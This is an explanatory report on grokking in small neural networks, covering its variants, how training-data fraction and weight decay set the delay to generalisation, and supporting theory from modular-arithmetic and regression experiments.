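# Experimental conditions for observing grokking and its variants in neural networks

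## What is grokking, and what are its variants?

Grokking is a pattern of delayed learning in which a neural network fits its training examples almost perfectly, performs badly on other examples of the same task for a long time, and then, with further training, comes to perform well on those too. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, reported the pattern in small networks trained at OpenAI on arithmetic tables. It surprised researchers because in large-scale deep learning, as *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out, test performance usually follows training performance closely. Later experiments found variants in which networks generalise late but only partly, or generalise and then lose the ability.

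### Accuracy, loss and weights

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Researchers divide the examples into a training set, which they use to adjust the weights, and a test set, which they use only to check whether the network has found a general solution. Many authors call the test set a "validation set". At each training step, an optimiser works out which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error on the training examples, and shifts the weight a little that way. In full-batch training, every step uses the whole training set, so one step is also one epoch, a complete pass through the training data.

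Accuracy is the share of examples for which the network's top-ranked answer is correct. Loss is a graded measure of error, and it is the quantity that the optimiser actually reduces. In a classification task the network produces one number for each possible answer, a logit, and the answer with the largest logit is its prediction. The softmax function turns the logits z(1), …, z(n) into probabilities:

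p(c) = exp z(c) / [exp z(1) + … + exp z(n)]

The cross-entropy loss on one example is −log p(correct answer), and the training loss is the average of this over the training set.

Cross-entropy loss can keep falling after accuracy reaches 100%. Take a task with 113 possible answers, and suppose that the correct answer's logit exceeds the other 112, all equal, by 5. The network then gives the correct answer a probability of 0.57, for a loss of 0.56. A gap of 10 reduces the loss to 0.005, and a gap of 20 to about 0.0000002, but accuracy is 100% in all three cases. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, use this fact to explain why a network's weights keep moving after it has fitted its training set, because the loss is still above zero. Cross-entropy also penalises confident mistakes heavily, so a network that is confidently wrong on the test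 set can have a far higher test loss than one that guesses uniformly, which has a loss of 4.7 with 113 answers.

Some experiments use squared error instead. The target is a list with a 1 for the correct answer and a 0 for every other answer, and the loss is the sum of the squared differences between this list and the network's outputs. Squared error is lowest when the outputs equal the targets, so increasing the logits beyond that point does not reduce the loss further.

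The weight norm, the square root of the sum of a network's squared weights, measures their overall size. Weight decay limits it. *A Survey on Grokking* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026) presents the textbook version, which adds a penalty proportional to the squared norm to the loss. AdamW, the optimiser in most grokking experiments, instead shrinks the weights directly, multiplying each one at every step by 1 − (learning rate × decay), where the learning rate sets the size of the optimiser's steps. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 1, the factor is 0.999, and a weight that received no other updates would halve in about 700 steps.

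Before training, the weights are small random numbers whose typical size follows a standard recipe. An experimenter can scale them all up or down by an initialisation multiplier, and this choice affects what kind of learning follows. In lazy training, which Bertolotti and Cazzola also call the kernel regime, the weights θ stay so close to their starting values θ₀ that a linear formula describes the network well:

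f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + ∇f(x, θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x, θ₀) measures how sensitive the output for input x is to each weight at the start of training. In lazy training, it acts as a fixed set of features, and the network only learns how to weight them. In rich training, the weights change enough for the network to form new internal features. A lazy network tends to overfit, doing well only on the training set. In one family of theories, the delay in grokking is the time a network takes to leave the lazy regime.

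### The discovery

Power and colleagues trained a network on some of the entries in the table of a binary operation, a ∘ b = c, such as modular addition, modular division or the composition of permutations. The network had to fill in the missing entries, a problem the researchers compare to a Sudoku. They represented each number or permutation as a separate abstract symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 8 comes after 7. The network was a two-layer transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) with about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols.

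Their main run trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely improved until about step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to reach the same level. Test loss rose from around step 100 to around step 100,000 before falling, so the network would have appeared to be getting worse for most of that period.

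The run is an extreme case because the researchers chose its settings to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. They allowed a million steps and used Adam with no weight decay, whereas most of their experiments used AdamW, a closely related optimiser, with a weight decay of 1 and stopped at 100,000 steps. Generalisation typically came late only when the training set was near the smallest size from which the network generalised within the allotted steps. With more data, the two accuracy curves rose closer together. Even so, the run showed that a network can grok without explicit weight decay, which several later theories have had trouble explaining.

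### A standard experiment: addition modulo 113

Much of the later work uses a simpler set-up popularized by *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). The task is to add two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs. A random 30% of them, about 3,830, form the training set, and the other 8,900 or so form the test set. The share of all possible examples used for training is called the training fraction, or coverage.

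The network is a one-layer transformer of width 128, so it represents each input symbol as a list of 128 numbers. Its four attention heads move information between the symbols, and a layer of 512 units then processes it. The input is a, b and an equals sign, and the output is 113 logits. Nanda and colleagues trained the network for 40,000 full-batch steps using AdamW, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. They did five runs, each with a different random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a run). In all five, training accuracy quickly reached 100%, and test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 steps.

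Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, followed one run on the same task more closely. Training accuracy was perfect by step 200, when the weight norm peaked. The test loss began to fall at about step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000. The pre-grokking period is when the network has fitted the training set but test accuracy is still poor. The grokking delay is the number of steps from fitting the training set to reaching a chosen test accuracy. The delay here was a little under 6,000 steps, though the exact figure depends on the accuracy threshold, which differs between studies.

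A network can fit the 3,830 training pairs by memorising them. In the pure case, it works as a lookup table that stores only the answers to those pairs, so having stored 17 + 40 = 57 doesn't help it with 18 + 39. Such a network has perfect training accuracy and a test accuracy near chance, which is 1 in 113, or 0.9%. Memorisation can also be slightly less literal. Varma and colleagues mention a version that gives (a, b) and (b, a) the same answer. With a random 30% of the table for training, such a network would get roughly 30% of the test pairs right without having learned to add, so a test accuracy well above chance is weak evidence of generalisation on this task.

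The alternative is a rule that covers the whole table. Nanda and colleagues took their trained network apart and identified the rule it used, which treats numbers as angles on a circle:

1. For a handful of whole numbers k, the network converts a and b into the sines and cosines of the angles 2πka/113 and 2πkb/113.
2. It combines these, by the standard trigonometric identities, into the sine and cosine of 2πk(a + b)/113.
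3. For each candidate answer c it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), and adds up the results for all the values of k to get the logit of c.

For a = 100 and b = 50, the correct answer is 150 − 113 = 37. With c = 37, the angle in the last step is 2πk, a whole number of turns, so every cosine equals 1. For any other c, the cosines differ and partly cancel, so the logit is smaller. The network in their main experiment used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The procedure does not depend on which pairs were in the training set.

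Training accuracy cannot show whether a network has memorised the training data or learned the rule, since both give 100%. Test accuracy is also an imperfect measure of when the network learns the rule. Nanda and colleagues found that the trigonometric mechanism grew gradually while test accuracy was still poor, and that accuracy jumped later, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorised solution. The sudden rise in test accuracy is therefore compatible with a slow change in the weights.

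In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) trained over a thousand small networks on a simpler task. They call grokking "a contingent phenomenon" that disappears when the network size, weight decay or amount of data is wrong. With too little weight decay, their networks never got past memorising the training data. More weight decay produced grokking, and still more made training and test loss fall together, with almost no delay.

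### The variants

Grokking occurs when a network reaches good test accuracy long after its training accuracy has become near perfect. The definition is not strict. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, researchers regard a curve as more "grokking-like" when the gap is longer, training accuracy is near perfect rather than stagnant at a lower level, and test accuracy jumps more abruptly. Grokking differs from ordinary learning, in which both accuracies rise together, and from memorisation, in which test accuracy never rises.

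Varma and colleagues added two variants, semi-grokking and ungrokking, and predicted both before looking for them. They argued that a memorised solution needs larger weights for every extra training example, while a general rule needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. If so, there should be a critical dataset size, below which a network under weight decay memorises and above which it generalises. Near that size the two solutions might coexist, and they found runs of this kind, which they called semi-grokking. In one, test accuracy rose late to 83%. Some other runs plateaued at an intermediate test accuracy and later reached full accuracy, so the label depends partly on how long the experimenter waits. To test for ungrokking, the researchers took networks that had reached perfect test accuracy on the full table and continued training them on a small part of it. Training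 accuracy stayed at 100%, but test accuracy fell, in many cases almost to zero.

Prakash and Martin described a different kind of loss of generalization, which they call anti-grokking, in a workshop paper, *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025), and at greater length in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026). They trained a small network for ten million steps on 1,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits, using squared error, no weight decay and initial weights eight times the usual size. Test accuracy peaked at around one million steps and then dropped to about 50%, while training accuracy remained perfect. They summarize the drop as a return to chance, which overstates it for this experiment because chance on ten digits is 10%.

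In joint collapse, training accuracy falls along with test accuracy. In *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026) observed it in the modulo-113 experiment when they trained the inner layers with Muon, a newer optimiser. They count a failure when training and test accuracy both drop below 90% after the network has grokked. Accuracy can recover. In one run, test accuracy fell to 17% shortly after step 44,700 and was back at 100% by step 46,000.

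| Pattern | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Does the dataset change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grokking | Near perfect early, and stays there | Poor for a long time, then good | No |
| Semi-grokking | Near perfect early, and stays there | Poor for a long time, then rises but stops well short of perfect | No |
| Ungrokking | Near perfect on the examples that remain | Falls after grokking | Yes, training continues on a smaller dataset |
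| Anti-grokking | Stays near perfect | Falls after grokking | No |
| Joint collapse | Falls suddenly after grokking | Falls at the same time | No |

The accuracy curves of ungrokking and anti-grokking can look the same, but ungrokking requires a smaller dataset, while anti-grokking happens when training continues on the original dataset with nothing else changed. The argument from critical dataset size predicts that a network will revert to memorising when examples are removed and weight decay is present. It doesn't explain why a network would lose its ability to generalise on unchanged data without weight decay, the condition in which Prakash and Martin saw the larger collapse.

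The vocabulary is also not yet settled. Tian and colleagues use "anti-grokking" for a way of dividing the addition table between training and test sets that prevents test accuracy from ever recovering. Their networks never generalise, so by the definitions in this report's table they show memorisation rather than grokking or anti-grokking.

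## How much training data does grokking need?

Grokking occurs within a range of training fractions. Below this range, a network memorises its training set but does not generalise in the time allowed. Above it, the network generalises almost as soon as it fits the training set. The range shifts with the size of the table and the strength of weight decay, and some tasks have no such range.

### The band in modular addition

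Nanda and colleagues repeated the modulo-113 experiment with different fractions of the input pairs as training data, then tried a smaller and a larger modulus. Weight decay was 1 unless the table lists another value.

| Modulus | Share of the table | Training pairs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 30% | 840 | Memorises with weight decay 1, groks with weight decay 5 |
| 113 | 10–20% | 1,280–2,550 | No generalisation in 40,000 epochs |
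| 113 | 30–50% | 3,830–6,380 | Groks, sooner with more data |
| 113 | 60–90% | 7,660–11,490 | Generalises at once |
| 401 | 5–10% | 8,040–16,080 | Memorises |
| 401 | 20–30% | 32,160–48,240 | Generalises at once |

Neither the fraction of the table used for training nor the number of training pairs determines the outcome alone. For modulus 401, 10% of the table was too little, even though it contains more pairs than the whole table for modulus 113. Training on 20% was ample for modulus 401 but too little for modulus 113. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the 840 pairs for modulus 53 are so easy to memorise that only stronger weight decay favours the general rule. They trained only three networks at each of the lower fractions for modulus 401, so grokking may well occur in a narrow band between 10% and 20%.

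Researchers who want to study the delay pick a fraction inside the band. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses 20% of the addition table for modulus 97, on the grounds that larger fractions give generalisation without the delay. But the original run by Power and colleagues, which used division with the same modulus and no weight decay, generalised extremely late even with 50% of the table. The fraction needed to avoid the delay therefore depends on the set-up.

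The amount of data needed also depends on the operation. Power and colleagues found that symmetric operations such as x + y tend to need less data than closely related ones where order matters, such as x − y. Subtraction and division needed about the same amount, which is expected because the network receives only arbitrary symbols. The non-zero numbers modulo a prime p are all powers of a single number, so division modulo p is subtraction modulo p − 1 with the symbols renamed. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network did not generalise within 100,000 steps at any training fraction up to 95%.

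### How the time grows as the data shrinks

Power and colleagues measured the time to generalise on the composition of permutations of five objects, which has a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. They trained for up to 500,000 steps and took the median of seven seeds. At around 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point of data (144 entries) lengthened the time to 99% test accuracy by 40–50%. Compounded over five points, this makes the time five to eight times as long. The time to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and tended to fall as the set shrank, so almost all the extra time is grokking delay. The network still eventually reached 100% test accuracy in this range, whereas in most learning problems having less data would lower the accuracy.

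Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, found a much gentler slope. Kataria trained networks with two hidden layers, and no attention, on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97, in 384 combinations of settings. Among the 297 runs that reached 95% test accuracy within 150,000 steps, the time to get there followed

T ∝ D^(−2.04)

where D is the training fraction and the other settings stay the same. Doubling the data makes generalisation about four times faster. By this formula, going from 30% to 25% would multiply the time by only 1.45.

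The difference probably comes in part from the data fractions each experiment tested. Kataria used 30%, 50%, 70% and 97%, and some runs had a gap of only 100 steps between fitting the training data and generalising, so the power law also covers a good deal of ordinary learning. A power law also predicts a finite time to generalise for every fraction above zero, so it cannot stay accurate all the way down to a threshold below which the network never generalises. The departure from a power law is visible in *ILDR* (2026), a test of an early-warning signal for grokking, which reports generalisation at step 15,800 with 20% of the data, 3,800 with 30%, 3,000 with 40% and 3,100 with 50%. Kataria ran most configurations with a single seed, and the basic formula leaves 27% of the variance unexplained, so the exponent is better treated as a rough average than as a law.

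### Why there is a critical size

The long delays in the original experiments occurred near what *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) calls a critical fraction, the share of the data above which the network generalises perfectly. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation for such a threshold, using a toy network that gives each number i a trainable position in space, its embedding E(i). The network adds the embeddings of a pair of numbers and passes the sum to a decoder, a small network that produces the answer. The task is addition without a modulus, and i + j counts as the same example as j + i.

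Suppose that the training set contains 0 + 4 and 1 + 3, which have the same answer. If the decoder fits both examples, and never gives the same output for two different inputs, then the two inputs must coincide:

E(0) + E(4) = E(1) + E(3)

The four embeddings then form a parallelogram. Training on 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 likewise gives E(1) + E(5) = E(2) + E(4). Adding this to E(0) + E(4) = E(1) + E(3) and cancelling gives E(0) + E(5) = E(2) + E(3). A network trained on 0 + 5 will then also get 2 + 3 right without having seen it.

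With enough such equations, the embeddings must be evenly spaced on a straight line. For the numbers 0 to 5, seven of the 21 possible pairs can be enough. (Liu and colleagues count eight, but 2 + 4 appears twice in their list.) Each answer must still appear at least once in training for the network to learn to output it, but the network can compute the answers to the other pairs from the embeddings' positions on the line. With too few equations, some embeddings' positions are not fixed, and the network can fit every training example without placing the embeddings on a line.

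The numbers 0 to 9 form 55 pairs. Liu and colleagues calculated that the chance that a random training set forces the numbers' embeddings onto a line rises sharply when the set contains about 40% of the pairs, or 22, and their trained networks showed a threshold at the same fraction. For permutations of three objects, which form 36 pairs, the threshold was about 50%. Because order matters when composing permutations, deducing a new parallelogram takes three known ones instead of two.

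The same equations explain why the time grows without limit near the threshold. Liu and colleagues model the embeddings as moving downhill on a penalty, the average squared violation of the equations. The deviation from the line then splits into independent components, each of which shrinks as e^(−λt) at its own rate λ. Two of the rates are always zero, because shifting or stretching the whole line violates no equation. The third-smallest rate, λ₃, controls the slowest component that matters, and the number of steps for that component to shrink by a factor of e is

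n = 1/(λ₃η)

where η is the learning rate of the embeddings. With η = 0.001, a λ₃ of 0.1 gives 10,000 steps and a λ₃ of 0.01 gives 100,000. More data raises λ₃ on average. Below the critical size λ₃ is usually zero, which means that at least one direction is unconstrained, and no amount of further training will correct it.

This theory gets the trend right but not the exact times. It leaves out how the decoder learns. It predicts when the network forms a good representation and so generalises, but not when it fits its training set, so it can't predict the delay between the two. It also transfers poorly to embeddings with many dimensions, where a network can generalise from structure in a few dimensions and ignore disorder in the rest.

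### Four phases at a fixed amount of data

To study the delay, Liu and colleagues sorted runs into four phases, according to whether and when each accuracy passed 90%.

| Phase | Training accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Test accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 steps or more |
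| Memorisation | Yes | No | – |
| Confusion | No | No | – |

Liu and colleagues' main phase diagrams for addition keep the data fixed, with 45 pairs for training and 10 for testing. They vary the decoder's learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.01 and its weight decay from 0 up to 10 or 20, depending on the loss. At high learning rates, the network memorises if weight decay is low, but strong weight decay leads to confusion, where it cannot fit even the training set. Grokking occurs in a strip between comprehension and memorisation, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that it comes from badly tuned settings. These networks trained on 82% of all pairs, so plenty of data does not always prevent delayed generalisation or even lasting memorisation.

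### Larger tables need a smaller share

The counting argument may also explain why modulus 401 needs a smaller share of its table than modulus 113. Determining p embeddings, apart from the shift and the stretch, takes p − 2 independent equations, while the number of pairs grows with p².

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) proves that, for addition modulo M, on the order of M log M random pairs out of M² are enough to preserve the features that generalise. The required fraction therefore falls roughly as (log M)/M, and the paper's experiments follow the predicted boundary closely. Between moduli 113 and 401, (log M)/M falls by a factor of 2.8. Nanda and colleagues found thresholds between 20% and 30% for 113 and between 10% and 20% for 401, which are compatible with that decrease but also with a much weaker dependence on M.

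Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, derive a weaker one, and they connect it to the delay. They compare lazy and rich training in a two-layer network:

- **Lazy training.** The network cannot reach a low squared error on the whole table unless it has seen at least some constant fraction of it, however large the modulus. It works with fixed features and the symbols are arbitrary, so addition is exactly as hard for it as any version of the table with the symbols scrambled.
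- **Rich training.** Roughly p^(5/3) of the p² pairs are enough, a fraction that falls as p^(−1/3). The condition is that the network fits the training set and its correct logits lead the others by a wide margin relative to its largest weight.

A training set between these two sizes is large enough for the rich network to generalise but too small for the lazy one. If the network starts lazy and turns rich only after it has fitted the training set, it will overfit first and generalise later. This explains the delay and the lower edge of the band well. The explanation of the upper edge is weaker, because the theorem shows that lazy training fails below a constant fraction but doesn't show that it succeeds above it. Mohamadi and colleagues also leave open whether a large squared error must mean poor accuracy, since a network can rank the right answer first even when its outputs are far from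 their targets.

### A larger modulus with the same inputs

*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) found what looks like the opposite pattern, with larger moduli needing a larger share of the data. Ootani used a transformer with only 11,856 weights and reported grok rates over several seeds because single runs had proved misleading. A run counted as grokking if its test accuracy ever reached 70%. Most of the tasks combine four digits from 0 to 9, so they have 10,000 possible inputs whatever the modulus.

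| Task | 5% coverage | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a·b + c·d) mod 7 | 0/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| (a·b + c·d) mod 9 | – | 2/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| (a·b + c·d) mod 10 | – | 0/5 | 3/5 | 5/5 |
| ((a + b)·(c + d)) mod 10 | – | 0/3 | 0/3 | 3/3 |

Ootani puts the threshold near 5–10% coverage for moduli 7 and 9, and at 20–40% for modulus 10. These figures are rough because each setting had only three to five seeds, and modulus 9 was not tested below 10%. A larger test used ten seeds per setting and 2,000 training examples. With modulus 8, all 10 runs grokked for each formula. With modulus 10, 4 of 10 runs grokked for the sum of products and 3 of 10 for the product of sums. The modulus therefore had a large effect and the formula almost none. At 3,000 examples, neither had much effect, and at least 9 of 10 runs grokked in every case.

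Ootani's results are consistent with those on larger tables. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, a larger modulus makes the table larger, so the same percentage of it contains many more examples. Ootani's set of inputs stays the same size, so a larger modulus only makes the task harder.

Ootani attributes the extra difficulty to the number of different answers. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate that factor, because the inputs are always the digits 0 to 9 and a smaller modulus also makes some of them equivalent. Modulo 7, the digits 0 and 7 are interchangeable, as are 1 and 8, and 2 and 9. The 10,000 inputs amount to only 7⁴ = 2,401 distinct cases, compared with 10,000 for modulus 10, so training on the same fraction of inputs covers a much larger share of the distinct cases.

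Merged inputs cannot fully explain the pattern either. On a smaller task, (a·b + c) mod M with 1,000 inputs, the order was as expected at 60% coverage, with every run grokking for moduli up to 8, half for 9 and 30% for 10. At 30% coverage, however, all 10 runs grokked for modulus 6 and none did for modulus 5. Ootani suggests that moduli that divide evenly into the ten digits behave differently, and treats the link with the modulus as a pattern that holds only well above the threshold.

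These experiments are also better evidence about whether a network generalises than about how late it does so. In Ootani's example curves for (a + b) mod 10, training accuracy is only slightly ahead of test accuracy, and there is no long period before grokking.

### Changing the task instead of adding data

If grokking depends on the fraction of possible inputs covered in training, splitting a task into parts with smaller tables should help. Ootani tested this on (a·b + c·d) mod 10, using 160 training examples in each setup. A single network trained on 160 examples of the complete task, or 1.6% of the 10,000 possible inputs. A pipeline used one network for multiplication and another for addition, each trained on 80 of the 100 entries in its table. At a weight decay of 0.1, the pipeline passed the 70% mark in 10 of 10 runs and the single network in 0 of 10. At a weight decay of 0.01, the pipeline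 passed it in 4 runs and the single network in none.

The pipeline also had the advantage of being trained on the intermediate results. To control for this, Ootani trained a single network on the same 160 complete examples to write out both products before the final answer. This network also failed in all ten runs, at both strengths of weight decay, so the coverage mattered more than the extra supervision.

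However, the pipeline did not always learn the rule. In one run, it was right in 97% of cases where the pair of intermediate results had appeared in the addition network's training data, but in only 10% of the others. If all pairs came up equally often, its overall accuracy would be about 80%, enough to count as grokking in this study even though the addition network had mostly memorised its table.

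The base in which numbers are written also affects how much data a network needs. Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, trained transformers on one step of the Collatz map, which takes n to n/2 if n is even and to 3n + 1 if it is odd. The networks read the digits of n (at most 200,000) and wrote the digits of the result. To reach 90% test accuracy within 30,000 steps, they needed about 410 training integers in base 6 and about 6,200 in base 8, with two seeds for each. Every run in these two bases fitted its training set within 1,500 steps, and a long delay before generalisation appeared only when the training set was too small for the base. Gomezjurado Gonzalez links this to the critical dataset size that Varma and colleagues derived from how efficiently networks memorise.

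Carrying explains the gap between the bases. In base 6, three times any digit leaves a remainder of 0 or 3, so an incoming carry of at most 2 never changes the outgoing carry. In base 8, three times the digit 5 is 15, and an incoming carry of 1 makes it 16, which raises the outgoing carry from 1 to 2. One digit can therefore affect others several places away. Gomezjurado Gonzalez wrote down the predicted order of the bases before training, then tested this explanation by replacing 3n + 1 with 5n + 1. The bases divisible by 5 became the easy ones, and base 6 became about as hard as base 8.

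Another test suggests that what a network learns during the delay can substitute for data. Gomezjurado Gonzalez took a base-8 network trained to convergence on a small set, froze the half that processes the input, and attached a new, untrained half to produce the output. With 1,000 training integers, the new half reached 96% test accuracy, compared with 27% when the frozen half had random weights.

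## How do weight decay and initial weight size set the delay?

When a network trains with weight decay, the grokking delay is roughly inversely proportional to the decay strength and grows with the logarithm of the size of the initial weights. Halving the decay roughly doubles the delay, while doubling the initial weights adds a fixed number of steps. Several groups have derived this relationship from different starting points, and it fits some experiments much better than others. With very weak decay, the network may not generalise before the experiment stops, and with very strong decay, it cannot fit even the training set.

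### Training and test loss at different weight norms

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, traced the delay to a mismatch between the training loss and the test loss. They measured how low the training loss can go at a given weight norm by rescaling the weights back to that norm after every step, so that training could change only their direction. Repeating this for many norms gives two curves:

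- **Training loss is L-shaped.** It is high when the weights are too small to fit the data, then falls to nearly zero and stays there at all larger norms.
- **Test loss is U-shaped.** It is lowest in a band of intermediate norms, the "Goldilocks zone", and rises on both sides.

To the right of this band, a network can fit the training set and still do badly on the test set. If it starts there, it soon finds weights that fit, after which the gradient of the training loss almost vanishes. Weight decay is then the only thing that moves the weights much. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, it shrinks the norm from its starting value w₀ as

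w(t) ≈ w₀ e^(−ηλt)

so the network reaches the norm w_c at which it generalises after about ln(w₀/w_c)/(ηλ) steps. A network that starts below w_c should generalise quickly whatever the decay. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark think that the standard recipe for initial weights usually gives a norm no larger than w_c, which would explain why grokking is rare in ordinary training.

They first tested this on a small network, the student, trained to imitate another network with fixed random weights, the teacher. The student trained on 100 examples, and an answer counted as correct if its error was below 0.01. With an initialisation multiplier of 0.5, the student generalised quickly at every strength of decay. With a multiplier of 2, it never generalised without decay, generalised late with a decay of 0.03, and sooner with a decay of 1. Across more closely spaced decay values, the number of steps to 95%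 test accuracy was inversely proportional to the decay, but the number to 95% training accuracy did not depend on it.

### Inducing grokking, and removing it

By the same reasoning, starting with oversized weights and using a small training set should produce grokking on ordinary data. The small training set helps because more data widens the range of weight norms at which the network generalises. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark tried this on MNIST digits, IMDb film reviews and QM9 molecular properties.

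| Data | Training examples | Initialisation multiplier | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, squared error | 1,000 | 9 in the tests of weight decay | Fitted quickly, test accuracy rose much later |
| MNIST, cross-entropy | 200 | 100 | Test accuracy reached 30–40% early, stalled, then rose to about 75% |
| IMDb | 1,000 | 6 | Fitted within about 100 steps, test accuracy began to rise at around 1,000 |
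| QM9 | 200 | 3 | Test loss fell sharply at around 10,000 steps |

The review and molecule networks did not grok with the usual initial weights. The results are weaker than on arithmetic. The cross-entropy run on MNIST is closer to semi-grokking, since its late rise stops at 75%. The molecule experiment used no weight decay, so something else must have produced the late improvement. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark suggest that training itself has a regularising effect there.

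They concede that a large multiplier is an artificial way to get grokking, and that it does not explain why networks trained on arithmetic grok from standard initial weights. They argue that the right weight norm depends on how the network represents its inputs. At first the numbers' embeddings are random, and the rest of the network must learn roughly p² separate cases for a p × p table. Once the embeddings are orderly, it needs to learn only about p cases, which requires much smaller weights. A starting norm that suits the disordered embeddings is therefore too large for the orderly ones.

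In the modulo-113 transformer, the norm behaved as this account requires. It rose while the network memorised, peaked during pre-grokking, and was below its initial value by the time the network generalised. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark then started the transformer at 0.8 times the usual norm and rescaled the weights after every step to keep it there. With the norm fixed, training and test accuracy rose almost together. This intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation between norm and accuracy, but it shows only that the delay in this set-up depends on the norm being free to grow. It doesn't show that the general rule forms because the norm shrinks.

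The account also connects to the critical dataset size. In a toy version of addition, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark describe the network's state by two numbers, its weight norm and the disorder of its embeddings. After memorisation, weight decay reduces the norm until the training loss begins to rise again. The network then moves along this boundary towards more ordered embeddings, because they let it fit the data with smaller weights. With 45 or 55 training pairs, the boundary leads to the general solution, and the network reaches it faster with 55. With 25 or 35, the boundary does not lead there, so further training cannot help.

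On modular addition, the inverse relationship between the delay and weight decay held for each random seed across roughly two orders of magnitude of decay, though some seeds were consistently slower than others. On MNIST it held only for decay between about 0.1 and 1. Stronger decay interfered with training, and with weaker decay the network generalised sooner than the formula predicts.

The weight norm is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, point out that many common networks are homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all their weights by c multiplies every output by a fixed power of c. In a two-layer network of this kind, doubling all the weights quadruples every logit and leaves the top-ranked answer unchanged. Such a network can therefore represent the same classifiers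 at every norm, so a special band of norms can arise only from the training process. Bertolotti and Cazzola also cite experiments by Golechha in which networks grokked under negative weight decay, which increases the norm.

### The delay in linear regression

Linear regression shows more exactly which weights matter. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the correct answer is always 0. The only training example is (x₁, x₂) = (10, 0), the test example is (10, 1), and both weights start at 8.

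The model's training prediction is 10w₁. The second weight has no effect on it, because x₂ is 0, so the gradient of the training loss with respect to w₂ is exactly zero. With half the squared error as the loss, a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, one step of gradient descent gives:

- w₁ → (1 − 0.1 − 0.001) w₁
- w₂ → (1 − 0.001) w₂

The first weight shrinks by about 10% per step, almost entirely because of the training example. The squared training error starts at 6,400 and falls below 0.01 in 63 steps. At that point, w₂ is still about 7.5 and the squared test error is about 58.

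From here on, the test error depends almost entirely on w₂. Its contribution starts at 8² = 64 and falls as

64 (1 − 0.001)^(2t) ≈ 64 e^(−0.002t)

The factor of 2 appears because the error is the square of the weight. The error takes ln(6,400)/0.002, or about 4,380, steps to reach 0.01. With a decay of 0.1 it takes ten times as long, about 43,800 steps, while the time to fit the training example barely changes. With no decay, w₂ stays at 8 and the model never generalises. Starting w₂ at 16 instead of 8 adds only ln(2)/0.001, or about 690, steps.

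The test error in this example falls smoothly from the start, with no plateau. But if an answer counts as correct only when its squared error is below 0.01, test accuracy is zero for about 4,380 steps and then 100%. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) also found that a plateau appeared in regression with many weights when they replaced the smooth error with a measure of how many answers fall within a threshold.

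A larger model works the same way. If it has m weights and n training examples, with m greater than n, the weights can move in at least m − n independent directions without changing any training prediction. The random starting values along these directions remain until decay removes them. The model's features are fixed, so its delay cannot come from a switch from lazy to rich training.

### The theorem

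Xu, Vardi and Safran turned this argument into a proof for ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. They call it the first end-to-end proof of grokking. It shows that the model fits the training data early, generalises badly for a long time afterwards, and eventually generalises.

Let t₁ be the last step at which the training error is at least ε, and t₂ the first at which the test error is down to c, where c is at least ε. With high probability,

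t₁ ≤ n ln(6b²‖θ₀‖²/ε) / (2ηs)

t₂ ≥ ln[ (m − n)ν² / (2(√(c/σ) + ‖θ*‖)²) ] / (4ηλ)

θ₀ is the list of starting weights, each drawn at random with variance ν², and θ* is the list of correct weights. No example's feature vector is longer than b. s measures how strongly the training examples constrain the least-constrained direction, and σ measures the least that an error in the weights can add to the test error. The decay λ appears only in the second bound, so a small enough λ produces a delay of any length without increasing the bound on how long the model takes to fit its training set.

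The bounds hold under these conditions:

- The correct answers are an exact linear function of the model's features, with no noise in the labels.
- There are more features than examples, by a margin that makes the starting weights large compared with the correct ones.
- There are enough examples for a model with small weights to generalise.
- The learning rate and the weight decay are both small.

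Xu and colleagues do not know how to extend the proof to noisy labels or to targets the model cannot represent exactly. With their current methods, a very small weight decay might prevent generalisation altogether in those cases.

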